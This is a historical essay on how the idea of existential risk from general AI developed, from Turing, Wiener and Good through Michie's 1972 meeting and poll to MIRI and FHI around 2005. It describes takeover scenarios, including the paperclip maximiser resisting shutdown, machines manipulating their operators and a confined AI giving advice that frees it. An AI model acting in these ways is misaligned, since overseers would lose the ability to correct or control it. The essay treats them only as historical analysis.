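# Why AI scientists largely ignored existential risk from general AI in the early 2000s, and how that changed

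## What happened in 2005

Existential risk from artificial general intelligence is the possibility that an AI system of broad and very high ability will kill everyone or leave humanity permanently unable to recover. In the early 2000s hardly any AI scientists worked on it. The few people who did were mostly outside the field, such as a self-taught writer in the United States, a young philosopher at Oxford and some members of internet mailing lists. Short histories of the subject usually say that the group's main organisation, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, turned to identifying and managing such risks in 2005, and that scientists of the time largely ignored them. The histories are right about the neglect, but the date is less certain. AI scientists had not taken the danger seriously before 2005 either, though giving that date can suggest that they had and then stopped.

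### Terms, and the worry in brief

Artificial general intelligence (AGI), which older texts call "human-level AI", means an AI system that can do most intellectual tasks a person can. A narrow AI system does one kind of task, such as working out the quickest journey between two points, an example from Transpolitica's *The Singularitarian Stance*. Almost everything that AI laboratories produced in 2005 was narrow. A superintelligence would go well beyond AGI. In *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, Burden and colleagues (2023) use the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of superintelligence as a mind far ahead of the best human minds in practically every field, however it is built.

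Designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that outdid people at all intellectual work could design a better machine than people can, and that machine could design a better one still. The statistician I. J. Good named this process an intelligence explosion in the 1960s. The singularity is a supposed point at which technical progress becomes too fast to foresee, usually because of superintelligence. The mathematician Vinge (1993) popularized the term in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, where he predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards.

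Bostrom coined the term "existential risk" in 2002, according to *The Doomsday Invention*, a *New Yorker* profile of him (Khatchadourian, 2015). The term covers human extinction and any permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. Bostrom reasoned that the loss would be so close to infinite that even a tiny reduction in its probability has enormous value. By that reasoning, an event can be distant, even unlikely, and still deserve a great deal of work now.

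Both Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the self-taught writer who co-founded the Singularity Institute, came out of transhumanism, the movement that favours using technology to overcome human biological limits. They were enthusiastic about AGI before they began warning about it. In the 1990s they belonged to the Extropians, an online group of transhumanists who hoped to defeat disease and death and wanted superintelligence because it would help.

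An example that Bostrom published in 2003 illustrates their worry. Somebody gives a superintelligent system the job of making as many paperclips as possible. Turning the whole Earth, people included, into paperclip factories would raise output, and the system has no other goal that counts against doing so. Its overseers would try to switch it off, but it can't make paperclips while it is off, so its goal gives it a reason to stop them. If it is much more capable than they are, it will probably succeed. This requires no malice, and the same reasoning applies to almost any goal, because a system is more likely to reach its goal if it stays switched on, keeps that goal unchanged and gathers resources. Capping the goal does not obviously help. As Burden and colleagues explain, a system told to make a million paperclips and then shut down could never be perfectly sure of its count, so it would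 have a reason to keep counting, using ever more of the planet's matter.

One weak point in the argument is the assumption that such a system would choose its actions to maximise some quantity. Burden and colleagues remark that people, the most generally intelligent beings known, do not obviously behave like that, so human-level general intelligence does not require it. Whether a superintelligence would behave that way is unclear. The argument also assumes that a mind can be brilliant at prediction and planning while wanting practically anything. Someone who thinks instead that a sufficiently intelligent being would see what is right and do it has little reason to fear superintelligence and good reason to hurry it along. Yudkowsky held this view when he started the Singularity Institute.

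### Two institutes and a book

Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute in July 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, whom it described in its 2011 strategic plan as internet entrepreneurs. It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. According to MIRI's *2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, the founders wanted to bring about smarter-than-human AI as soon as possible because they assumed that a mind smarter than humans would also be more moral.

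The institute spent its first years in the Atlanta area and moved to the San Francisco Bay Area on 2 February 2005, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, an online chronology. That year its staff gave talks on AI and existential risk at Stanford University and at a conference on life extension, among other places, and the institute sponsored a transhumanist meeting in Caracas. Yudkowsky contributed chapters to *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which Bostrom co-edited and which came out in 2008. In December the investor Peter Thiel began matching other people's donations. Until that year the institute had operated largely through mailing lists, and its audience was still a mix of academics and futurists.

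Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford the same year. He had been a postdoctoral fellow in the philosophy faculty since about 2003, and he already knew James Martin, an IT entrepreneur turned futurist. *The Anti-Catastrophe League* (Ough, 2025) reconstructs what followed. Bostrom heard from the philosopher Julian Savulescu that Martin planned to fund research on the future at Oxford, and he made his case to the university's development office. According to institute legend, Bostrom captivated Martin at a fundraising dinner by talking about existential risk and transhumanism, but Bostrom remembers no single turning point. Martin's 2005 gift was the largest the university had ever received, and a small portion went to Bostrom, enough to fund a few people for three years.

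The institute began with a broader agenda than AI safety. Anders Sandberg, a neuroscientist by training and another former Extropian, interviewed there in July 2005 and started work the following January. According to Ough, the research agenda that Sandberg and Bostrom worked on in those years was mainly about the ethics of human enhancement. The staff also wrote about threats to humanity as a whole, including asteroids, nuclear war, nanotechnology and AI, but the institute gave AI much more attention only in the early 2010s. Burden and colleagues' description of the institute as focused on existential threats from advanced AI, among other large questions, fits its later years better than its start.

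The third event of 2005 was the publication of *The Singularity Is Near*, a best-seller by the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil that reached far more readers than either institute. Kurzweil predicted that people and machines would merge, and he dated the singularity to 2045. The *Timeline of AI safety* notes his favourable view of smarter-than-human AI. He expected people to use it to overcome the limits of their biology. The book therefore presented superintelligence to a wide public far more as a promise than as a warning, and its confident dates did not help the subject with sceptics. The astronomer Martin Rees, who had written a gloomy book about humanity's prospects in the coming century, had already placed Kurzweil and Vinge on or beyond the fringe, and he compared belief in a coming singularity to Christian belief in the Rapture.

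### Dating the institute's turn to risk

The usual date of 2005 for the Singularity Institute's change of purpose appears to come from a passage in which Khatchadourian mentions these three events together. He writes that in 2005 the institute "began to operate out of Silicon Valley", and that its main founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, published a stream of literature on the dangers of AI. He does not say that the writing began in 2005, or that the institute had a different aim the year before. Yudkowsky's messages and papers from 2000 to 2004, and his later recollections, suggest that the aim changed earlier, over two or three years.

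Yudkowsky (2008) recalls in *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth* that from 1996 to 2000 his whole aim was to get any superintelligence as fast as possible, using every method that seemed like it might work, preferably all at once. On 1 January 2000, he announced a plan in *SITE: The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000) to use open-source development to start an AI industry, with 2010 as his target date for the singularity.

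Fear of human extinction first led him to hurry AI along, and he had not yet considered that AI itself could kill everyone. *Is Rushing Friendly AI Our Best Hope of Preventing Grey Goo?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, records his early estimate that humanity had at most a 30 per cent chance of surviving. He expected a war with nanotechnology before 2015, but thought 2020 was a realistic date for an AI that could improve itself beyond human level. Since delay gave people more time to destroy themselves, he thought he couldn't be choosy about the kind of singularity he would accept.

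Founding the institute changed the method more than the aim. Yudkowsky added a note to the plan declaring much of it obsolete. He wrote that a private research team would now design the self-improving AI, and that the institute no longer meant to develop it as open source. In September 2000 Natasha Vita-More, a fellow transhumanist, asked on a mailing list whether the institute would study the coming singularity and ways of dealing with it, or exercise a belief system. Yudkowsky (2000) answered "Neither" in *Re: Simplify! A modest proposal* and wrote, "We're here to build the superintelligence."

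Yudkowsky's first doubt dates from the same year. He thought he had shown that if anything at all is right, then building a superintelligence is right, because a superintelligence would know what is right better than people do. The argument set aside cases in which life has no meaning, since nothing would then be right or wrong. But he realized that some people, probably including Brian Atkins, who was funding the institute, would prefer an AI not to kill them even if life were meaningless. Yudkowsky (2008) recounts in *That Tiny Note of Discord* that he took this for a small flaw in a nearly perfect theory and tried to fix it by working out how to write a fallback morality into an AI. This was the first time he had thought about the matter as a technical problem.

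The patch grew to book length in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001). Yudkowsky used the name Friendly AI for advanced systems that act to benefit people and do not harm them, and he wrote that the future of humanity was at stake in getting this right. He also discussed a scenario much like the paperclip story, in which an AI trying to solve the Riemann Hypothesis, a statement about prime numbers, turns the Solar System into computing hardware and exterminates humanity in the process. He presented this as an objection a sceptic might make, and answered hopefully that because everyone can see such behaviour is unfriendly, perhaps a designer can build an AI that fully understands how people make that judgement.

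That text appeared in June 2001, nearly four years before the move to California, and it alone rules out 2005 as the start of the institute's work on risk. But it does not show that Yudkowsky had given up his old plan. He later described Friendly AI, as he understood it in 2001, as a contingency plan for the "unlikely event" that his earlier philosophy was wrong. He still wanted the institute to start writing code as soon as it had enough money. Yudkowsky observes that because he raised the probability of his own error a little at a time, he could repair his arguments at each step and keep the strategy, so he never had to reconsider everything at once.

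By his account in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), the break came in late 2002, when he looked back at his AI proposals of 1997, saw what they would have done, and concluded that he had to stop and admit he was not ready to build anything. *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008) explains the idea behind this change. He had come to think in terms of optimisation processes, meaning anything that steers the future into a narrow range of outcomes, whether or not it resembles a mind. He had been comparing human intelligence with natural selection, and a device in an unfinished science-fiction story gave him a third case from which to generalise. On this view, an intelligence steers towards whatever outcome its design specifies, whether or not that outcome is good. He now thought his old design would have turned everything within its reach into generic tools, such as computers with no programs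 to run and stored energy with no use, and would have wiped out humanity for no purpose.

Yudkowsky wrote these recollections in 2008 as lessons in how to admit a mistake, so he may have made the story neater than it was. In *My Naturalistic Awakening* he says he is not really sure of the order of events, let alone the year. Documents from the time still fit the outline. In May 2004, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposed that a Friendly AI should aim at roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. Someone who expected a superintelligence to find the right goals unaided would not need such a proposal. On 29 December 2004, five weeks before the move, Yudkowsky (2004) mentioned in *Re: Conservative Estimation of the Economic Impact of Artificial Intelligence* that his belief in the "inevitable benevolence"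 of superintelligences was an error from earlier in his life. These documents show that he had changed his mind before 2005, though the date of late 2002 rests on his memory.

The institute's change of focus is harder to date than its founder's. MIRI says that it shifted its focus to alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend, around 2003. The history on its website places the change between 2000 and 2003 and lists nothing for 2005. Burden and colleagues write that it is not clear exactly when the institute stopped trying to create or speed up advanced AI and turned to the safety problems instead. The institute's formal statements support this. On its tax forms from 2000 to 2006, it gave its purpose as creating "a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", with no revision in 2005. In 2007 its stated purpose still included developing AGI,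 but with the words "safe" and "stable" added. The institute added humanity's survival to its mission statement in 2010, and even in 2013 it kept the option of building a smarter-than-human system itself if necessary.

The question may have no more precise answer, because building AI and reducing its risk were largely one project for the institute in those years. Its main remedy for dangerous AI was to build AI with reliably benevolent motives. By about 2003, the institute held that safety work had to come first, whereas it had earlier treated safety as a supplement to a plan for building AI quickly. In 2005 it gained a base near technology companies and wealthy donors, and a programme of talks under an executive director who had arrived in 2004. These changes made the work visible, which is perhaps why later writers dated it from that year.

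### AI scientists in the same year

As of 2005, AI scientists had never accepted existential risk from general AI as a concern. Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener and I. J. Good had each warned decades earlier that machines might escape human control, but no research programme had followed. The small organisations of 2005 hosted work that AI scientists were already ignoring.

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's leading professional body, held a symposium on machine ethics in the autumn of 2005. The *Timeline of AI safety* credits that meeting with marking out machine ethics as a field. Khatchadourian's claim that the association had paid virtually no attention to the ethical and social implications of its research before 2007 is therefore slightly too strong. But machine ethics concerns the values and rules machines use to make decisions, which is an issue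 for a hospital robot as well as for a superintelligence. Researchers can work on it without asking whether people could still correct a system more capable than themselves.

By 2005, an AI scientist could read about the dangers of general AI in a university library, without joining a transhumanist mailing list. Bostrom had written about superintelligence since the 1990s, at first mainly for other transhumanists. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, had published *Super-Intelligent Machines* in 2002. In November 2004, the legal scholar Richard Posner discussed the risks of AGI at some length in *Catastrophe: Risk and Response*. He worried that machines might become self-aware, reconsider their goals and refuse to take orders from a less intelligent species, and he seems to have reached his conclusions independently of Bostrom and Yudkowsky.

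## Concern among computing pioneers before 2000

Posner's worry that machines might stop taking orders was not new in 2004. In *AI Risk & Opportunity*, Muehlhauser (2012) traces the idea of machine takeover to 1863, when the novelist Samuel Butler predicted that people would become the inferior race and called for the destruction of every machine. For decades the idea appeared mainly in fiction. From 1951 onwards, several computing experts with enough standing to be heard argued in talks and journals that machines might take over. They disagreed about what the danger was and what to do.

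### Turing, Wiener and the obedient machine

Turing (1951), in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, briefly argued that people should expect machines to take control at some stage. Once people had found a method of making machines think, he expected the machines to outstrip "our feeble powers" before long. They would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. Turing gave no date and proposed no remedy. He was speaking as the guest on a weekly BBC radio discussion programme, and his talk was meant to give a panel something to argue about.

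Most of Turing's colleagues were trying to reassure the public. *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines* (Jones, 2004) compares talks that five British computer pioneers gave on the BBC in May and June 1951, and finds repeated assurances that their work would not lead to the "electronic brains" of the newspapers. Turing was the exception. He and two of the others discussed a remark by the nineteenth-century mathematician Ada Lovelace that a machine can do only what people know how to order it to do. Douglas Hartree of Cambridge accepted the remark because a machine follows its programmer's instructions blindly. Max Newman, who had largely started the Manchester computer project, had reservations because even a program of moderate length could run in ways its author could not predict. Turing rejected it, saying that a machine does what its programmers order, but that they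 need not know the consequences when they give the order.

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science*, Wiener (1960) attacked the idea, implied by Hartree's view, that only a dangerous programmer could produce a dangerous machine. Norbert Wiener was a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the founder of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Unlike Turing, he had evidence from a draughts program that adjusted its own strategy based on past games and, after ten to twenty hours of practice, could beat the man who had written it. Wiener thought that such techniques leave designers without an effective understanding of how their machine reaches its conclusions.

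The speed of machines made this dangerous. People might eventually understand anything a machine does, but if it works faster than they can follow, their criticism comes after the damage. This can happen even if the machine is no more intelligent than its operators. A switch doesn't help someone who doesn't know when to use it. Wiener compared such a person to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who falls over because he cannot feel where his limbs are.

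Wiener was just as worried about goals. He imagined a learning machine that decides when to launch a nuclear war. Its builders would have to train it on war games, because enough real wars to learn from would probably wipe out humanity. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country actually wanted, the machine might win on points at the cost of national survival. He concluded that people who cannot interfere with a machine once it has started had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". Bostrom's paperclip story described the same problem forty years later, but with a superintelligence.

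Wiener also compared intelligent machines to slaves. Owners want a slave to be both clever and subservient, but Wiener thought nobody could be completely both. His example was a clever Greek slave, who must often have run the affairs of a duller Roman master. The comparison is the weakest part of the essay, because Wiener never explains where a machine would get wishes of its own.

Arthur Samuel, the man the draughts program could beat, thought Wiener was wrong. In a reply in *Science* that September, quoted by Today in Science History, Samuel wrote that a machine is not a genie and has no will. He said that any intentions it seems to have are those its programmer specified, or "subsidiary intentions" that follow from them by rules the programmer laid down. This is a reasonable answer to the comparison with slaves, but it hardly addresses the war game, in which the country is lost even though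 the machine does what its program specifies. Samuel's account of subsidiary intentions even allows for such a failure, since a programmer who sets a goal does not list everything the machine will do to reach it. Samuel did not change his mind. Commenting on one of Wiener's earlier papers, Samuel (1981) called Wiener's later concern with automation "almost paranoid" and his fears largely unjustified.

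By the mid-1960s, magazines were covering the question. *Fortune* published Burck's *Will the computer outwit man?* (1964), and in U.S. News & World Report's *Machines Smarter Than Men?* Wiener said in an interview that machines could definitely get the upper hand if people were intellectually lazy about them. *Man and Machine in the 1960s* (Hong, 2004) discusses Wiener's essay alongside other fears of the decade, including nuclear war and mass unemployment. American manufacturers used seven general-purpose digital computers in 1951 and 7,500 ten years later, so job loss gave workers a more immediate reason to fear machines. Films such as *Colossus*, in which a computer takes over the world, kept the idea associated with science fiction.

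### Good and the last invention

I. J. Good was less afraid of intelligent machines than Wiener was and expected much more of them. In a 1959 passage that Muehlhauser quotes, Good described what he later called the intelligence explosion, and thought it might lead to Utopia or to "the extermination of the human race". He wrote that the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving human beings.

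Three years later, Good's *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* set out the steps. Engineers would begin with a machine that had the latent intelligence of a small lizard. For many times the money, they could probably build one with the latent intelligence of a baby, and for a little more, one with that of the baby Newton. They would educate this machine, teach it how it was made, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical successor. Science would then advance faster than ever. Good guessed that this would happen in 1978. He allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, and that a brain with too many neurons might be impossible to organise, but he thought a ceiling was unlikely.

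The essay appeared in *The Scientist Speculates*, an anthology subtitled as a collection of partly-baked ideas, and Good's discussion of the dangers was similarly undeveloped. He expected overpopulation and unemployment, and thought the machines could suggest what to do about both. He worried that machines in different countries might come into conflict, so he wanted there eventually to be only one, controlled by the United Nations. If America and Russia each built one first, he thought the two machines would presumably hold a summit and decide to join together. A selfish machine might refuse to design its own replacement, but he thought its owners could solve this by letting it improve itself instead. Good saw that the machines' motives mattered but assumed getting them right would be fairly easy.

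The famous version of this concern appears in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965). Good wrote that the first "ultraintelligent machine", his term for a superintelligence, would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Later writers often quote the sentence without this condition. The condition is also odd, because people would rely on the machine to tell them how to control it. The machine would have to be cooperative before anyone knew how to keep it cooperative, and Good did not explain how its builders could achieve that.

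I. J. Good's 1965 paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Most of the paper is a theory of how the brain works, which he hoped would help engineers build one. He did not write it as a warning, and his position then was close to Yudkowsky's in 2000.

Good took the danger more seriously in *Some future social repercussions of computers* (1970). He proposed an association to deal with it and hoped that people would have thoroughly discussed the safeguards by 1980. Like Bostrom later, he argued that the stakes were high enough to justify early work even if the machine was unlikely to arrive soon. In passages that Muehlhauser reproduces, Good also explained why people could not rely on switching off the power. The machine could recommend its own operators, have them well paid, choose older men who did not fear for their jobs, and later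 replace them with robots. People would therefore have to watch its motivation, as they do with politicians. The paper appeared in the first issue of a journal of environmental studies, where few AI scientists would have looked for it. The closest thing to the association he wanted was the Singularity Institute, which was founded thirty years later, at first to speed up the development of AI.

### The meeting at Villa Serbelloni

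Donald Michie, a friend of Good's from wartime code-breaking at Bletchley Park, tried hardest to interest the field itself. He directed a department of machine intelligence at Edinburgh, and from August 1970 he corresponded with the Rockefeller Foundation about a meeting on what he first called the social responsibility of the machine intelligence worker. Powell (2023), in *The ‘artificial intelligentsia’ and its discontents*, reconstructs the meeting from archives. Ten men gathered at Villa Serbelloni on Lake Como in June 1972. They included John McCarthy and Cordell Green of Stanford, and Robert Taylor and Daniel Bobrow of Xerox's Palo Alto laboratory. McCarthy had organised the 1956 workshop that gave artificial intelligence its name. Other participants came from IBM, Mitsubishi Electric and universities in Britain and America. Lord Balfour of Burleigh, a director of the Bank of Scotland,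 attended as a "lay assessor".

Michie's reading for the meeting included Good's 1965 paper but not Wiener's essay. He invited no philosophers or political scientists, and the villa's director thought the group badly needed some. Michie's wife, the psychologist Jean Hayes Michie, attended at his insistence, but the organisers gave her no place on the panel and Green left her out of his outline of the proceedings.

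Green's outline lists the threats the group discussed. People might lose their freedom by handing decisions to machines, or lose control because they no longer understood complex systems. Autonomous networks that ran cities might disregard human values. "Political megalomaniacs" might use machine intelligence to gain power, and democracies might use it to spy on people and coerce them. The group also feared cut-throat international competition to develop the technology. The list does not mention extinction, though Michie asked the participants in a questionnaire about the risk of an ultimate "take-over".

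The group suggested state monitoring of large databases to address the danger from megalomaniacs, and research on programs that could understand other programs to address loss of control. This research was a sensible response to Wiener's complaint that designers were losing track of their own machines, and it could have become a technical research topic. The signed conclusion stated that important social consequences were coming and that machine intelligence needed more time to develop, but it did not call for anyone to start the research.

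That April, before he came to the conference, McCarthy wrote to Michie that programs more intelligent than people in every way were probably possible, but that they depended on discoveries nobody had yet made, which might take five years or five hundred. He thought a machine as intelligent as a person would soon become much more intelligent by running on the next generation of computers. He did not expect it to want freedom or power, because programmers would have to build in those desires deliberately. By the time people understood intelligence well enough to build it, he argued, they would also know much more about how to use it, and they could ask the machine about the consequences of different policies. He therefore thought policy could wait, and he doubted that the conference would be worth the journey.

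This argument assumes that people will understand the intelligence they build, but McCarthy saw that they might not. They could instead let a system improve itself in ways nobody understood, which he told Michie might be dangerous without precautions. It might be easier for a machine built to make its designer press a reward button to control the designer than to please him. McCarthy dismissed the problem for the time being because the existing attempts were too primitive to do harm. His view of superhuman AI in 1972 was therefore close to Good's, but they differed about when to start work on the safeguards.

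Powell thinks the claim that it was "too early" was disingenuous and that money was one of the motives. The mathematician James Lighthill was completing a review of British AI research for the government, and Michie knew before the meeting that the review would threaten his funding. (The cuts that followed were part of what people later called an AI winter.) In April 1971 Michie had described the conference entirely in terms of threats. By the following summer its title referred to "implications" instead of "responsibility", and Green's outline gave roughly equal space to benefits, such as computer aids for artists and better education. The timing fits Powell's explanation but does not prove it. The charge of bad faith is harder to sustain against McCarthy, who had given Michie detailed reasons that did not depend on anyone's funding.

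Afterwards Michie pursued the subject nearly alone. He asked for £4,000 for a two-year study with the same group, although Balfour warned him that the others showed little support for it. He tried to arrange another meeting in Greece in 1974, 1975 and 1976, but each time he could not find enough money or participants. By the mid-1970s he corresponded about the subject mainly with Balfour, the banker, and he was inviting a historian and a Labour politician because AI researchers would not come. He raised the subject at a workshop in Leningrad in 1977 and proposed an undergraduate course at Edinburgh that would include it.

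### The 1972 poll

Michie also put the questionnaire from Lake Como to a larger group. In the *Nature* article *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, Michie (1973) reported the answers of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to machine intelligence. One question was about the risk of an ultimate "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines. About half of those who answered it called the risk "negligible", most of the others called it "substantial", and a few chose "overwhelming". Most of those polled also thought that success in machine intelligence would enhance human intellectual and cultural life.

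Nearly half of those who answered thought a takeover was a serious possibility, yet they still worked on or near the technology. Timing may help explain this, since people could believe in the danger and still leave it to others if it seemed decades away. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, counts 63 answers to the question of when computers would reach adult human intelligence, with a median of fifty years, or 2022. Grace adds that there seem to have been only five options, so some who chose fifty years may have had thirty-five in mind.

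Little more can be concluded from the poll. Michie gave no counts for the takeover question, and he did not explain how he had chosen the 67 or how many others had declined to answer. The article does not define a takeover, so one respondent may have had in mind a coup by machines and another the loss of control over telephones and sewage that the Serbelloni group had discussed. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* leaves open whether Michie ran the poll himself, though Powell traces the questionnaire to him. Michie himself wrote that such forecasts lacked an objective basis and that he could only record samples of opinion. He expected the study begun at Lake Como to take a number of years and hoped technical progress would give it a firmer basis. Grace knew of no other survey about human-level AI for the next three decades.

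The concern had respected supporters but almost none of the funding or institutions that keep a research subject going. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for one meeting. No journal, doctoral programme or regular conference formed around the question, and Michie's proposed course relied on a single paper about forecasting. Burden and colleagues describe nearly all thinking about alignment and human-level AI before 2000 as speculative, with neither a formal framework nor observations to support it. That is true of Good's timetable and Turing's talk, but less fair to Wiener, who had observed a learning program and stated a problem precisely enough for an engineer to work on it.

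### From Vinge to Joy

In the following decades, most writers on superhuman machines repeated Good's ideas. Julius Lukasiewicz wrote in 1974 that human survival might depend on building an ultraintelligent machine early, or that such a machine might make people redundant. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec accepted that intelligent machines threatened human existence. Muehlhauser reports that Moravec still thought people had little choice but to build them, because an asteroid or an unstoppable virus would come sooner or later and a more capable culture would have a better chance of surviving it.

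Vinge drew a darker conclusion from the same starting point. His 1993 essay, also known as *The coming technological singularity*, quotes Good's definition of the ultraintelligent machine. He credits the word "singularity" to John von Neumann, another pioneer of computing, but thinks von Neumann meant ordinary technical progress rather than superhuman minds. Vinge's main addition was an argument against locking the machine up. He asked readers to imagine being confined to a house by masters who thought a million times more slowly than they did. Over some years of their own time, the prisoners could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would happen to set them free. Good had hoped that a docile machine would explain how to control it, but the masters in Vinge's example cannot tell whether the advice they get will help them keep control or help the prisoner escape.

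The first technical work in this period came from Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni, AI scientists at the University of Washington who built "softbots", programs that carried out a user's requests on a computer network. In 1994 they presented *The First Law of Robotics*, subtitled "a call to arms", at the leading American AI conference. The title referred to Isaac Asimov's rule that a robot may not injure a human being. The paper dealt with the harm softbots might do, not with superintelligence. A softbot told to free some disk space, for example, might delete irreplaceable files, because it would pursue its goal and ignore anything the user had not thought to mention.

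Weld and Etzioni dealt with this inside the planner, the part of the program that searches for a sequence of actions leading to a goal. They added two kinds of instruction. With "dont-disturb", the user names a condition the program must not violate, such as that no file without a backup may be deleted. The planner then rejects or repairs any plan containing an action that would violate it. With "restore", the program may change a condition while it works but must change it back before it finishes, as when it decompresses a file to read it and then compresses it again. Weld and Etzioni did not try to define harm in general, so the user had to write down what mattered, and anything the user forgot remained unprotected.

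This was Wiener's problem in a form that others could test and improve, and it appeared in the field's main venue. But a softbot could do little more harm than losing someone's thesis. It could not stop its user from switching it off, so Weld and Etzioni did not need to ask how to correct a program more capable than its owner. They warned that society would reject autonomous agents unless their makers could show that they were safe. Their call did not lead to a sustained research programme.

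Bill Joy reached far more people in April 2000 with *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, a long article in *Wired* magazine. A conversation with Kurzweil had alarmed Joy, who was chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. He grouped intelligent robots with genetic engineering and nanotechnology because all three could produce things that copy themselves, which a small group with the right knowledge might release without a state's resources. He expected computers powerful enough for intelligent robots by about 2030. He proposed "relinquishment", meaning that people should give up research into the most dangerous kinds of knowledge.

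The replies were mostly about that remedy. Kurzweil agreed that the dangers were real but thought a broad ban would need something like a totalitarian state and would drive the work underground. John Seely Brown, Xerox's chief scientist, and his co-author Paul Duguid objected that Joy had projected the technologies forward without considering society's influence on them. They pointed out that public protest and regulation had already checked genetically modified food, which had looked unstoppable shortly before. They also considered autonomous robots a much more remote prospect than Joy did. The debate was about whether people should build such machines and hardly addressed how to control them.

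## How AI research moved away from general intelligence

By 2000, when Brown and Duguid called autonomous robots a remote prospect, most AI scientists were no longer trying to build machines with general intelligence. In slides for a talk, McCarthy (2004) noted that all the early workers in the field had aimed for human-level AI, and that an industrial kind of AI with limited goals appeared in the 1970s. In the years between, some of the founders had announced dates for reaching human-level AI that they could not meet, and funders had lost patience. The researchers who stayed in the field turned to separate problems where they could show results.

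### The early forecasts

Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, said in a 1957 talk that machines could already think, learn and create, and that "in a visible future" they would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind. He predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. Marvin Minsky, another founder, said in 1961 that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime". In 1967 he wrote that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. Muehlhauser (2016) collected these forecasts in a review for the Open Philanthropy Project, a charitable funder, and read many of them in their original context. He places the peak of the hype between 1956 and 1973.

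Two early beliefs made general intelligence look like a single problem with a single solution. Some researchers thought that great chess playing contained the essence of human intellect, so writing a champion program would reveal principles that applied to everything else. Some also expected to learn within a few years how people think, and then to be able to copy it.

Several of the famous forecasts are weaker evidence than they seem. In 1960 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant human-level AI, because in the same passage Simon expected people to keep jobs that need flexible handling of rough surroundings, such as operating earth-moving equipment. But Simon was making an economic argument about comparative advantage. People could keep those jobs even if machines could do all of them, as long as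 the machines were more useful elsewhere, so the passage fits either reading.

A forecast that *Life* magazine attributed to Minsky in 1970 is much less reliably sourced. The article said he expected a machine with the general intelligence of an average person within three to eight years, and one with incalculable powers soon afterwards. Minsky denied saying this. The reporter also made other errors, calling Alan Turing "Ronald" and claiming that a Stanford robot could explore the moon on its own for months, although it could barely get down a straight corridor.

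Most early publications on AI contained no forecast, and sceptics had less reason than optimists to write one. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had attended the 1956 Dartmouth workshop. In 1963 he considered what people would do if machines became smarter than them and started to take over, and answered that "this bridge is a long way in the future". At a panel discussion in 1961, McCarthy told John Pierce, the head of research at Bell Labs, that his general view of computing was almost completely false. Pierce replied that he was not at all converted. Minsky offered to bet that a computer of the day could eventually read handwriting faster than a person, and Pierce asked how long he would have to wait.

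Michie's 1972 poll showed a similar spread. About 27 per cent of respondents expected human-level AI within twenty years, and 42 per cent thought it would take more than fifty. McCarthy seems to have become more cautious. Moravec later wrote that McCarthy had founded the Stanford AI project in 1963 to build a fully intelligent machine within a decade. But McCarthy gave a range of "five to 500 years" in a 1972 letter to Michie; the earliest source Muehlhauser could find for that range was from 1977. Over-optimism was therefore common among the most prominent founders, but much less so among the people around them.

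### Two winters

Many early programs worked by search, trying sequences of moves until one reached the goal. Nilsson (2010), in *The Quest for Artificial Intelligence*, shows why this disappointed people, using the puzzle in which a player slides numbered tiles around a square frame. A three-by-three frame has 181,440 reachable arrangements, a four-by-four frame has more than ten trillion, and a five-by-five frame has nearly eight trillion trillion. Because of this growth, which researchers call the combinatorial explosion, a program could look clever on a small example and be useless on a slightly larger one.

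Researchers found ways to avoid searching every possibility, but usually for one problem at a time. In 1996 Richard Korf and a colleague were the first to publish the shortest solutions to a set of random five-by-five sliding-tile puzzles. They had found a better way to estimate how far an arrangement was from the goal, so their program could ignore most other arrangements. That kind of estimate depends on knowledge about sliding tiles, which does not help a program translate Russian.

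The first large cut in AI funding was to machine translation. In 1966 a committee advising the American government found that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation. After spending about 20 million dollars on the research, officials ended their support, according to Wikipedia's *AI winter*. An AI winter is a period in which funding and interest fall after researchers fail to deliver what people expected. Many histories date the first one from about 1973. That year James Lighthill's report gave the British government grounds to stop supporting AI research in all but two universities, and in the United States the defence research agency DARPA reduced its AI funding. Congress had already told the agency to fund research with a military purpose instead of basic science.

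Historians disagree about how severe this AI winter was. Nilsson, whom Muehlhauser quotes, calls the decade from about 1975 to 1985 "boomtimes", because the promise of applications kept overall funding up while basic research struggled. If he is right, funding shifted from general questions to useful products more than it disappeared.

After about 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI as something they might see in the next few decades. People who later searched for published forecasts found only three that individuals had made between 1971 and 1992, two of them by Moravec. All three extrapolated from the growth of computer power and relied little on what AI programs could do at the time.

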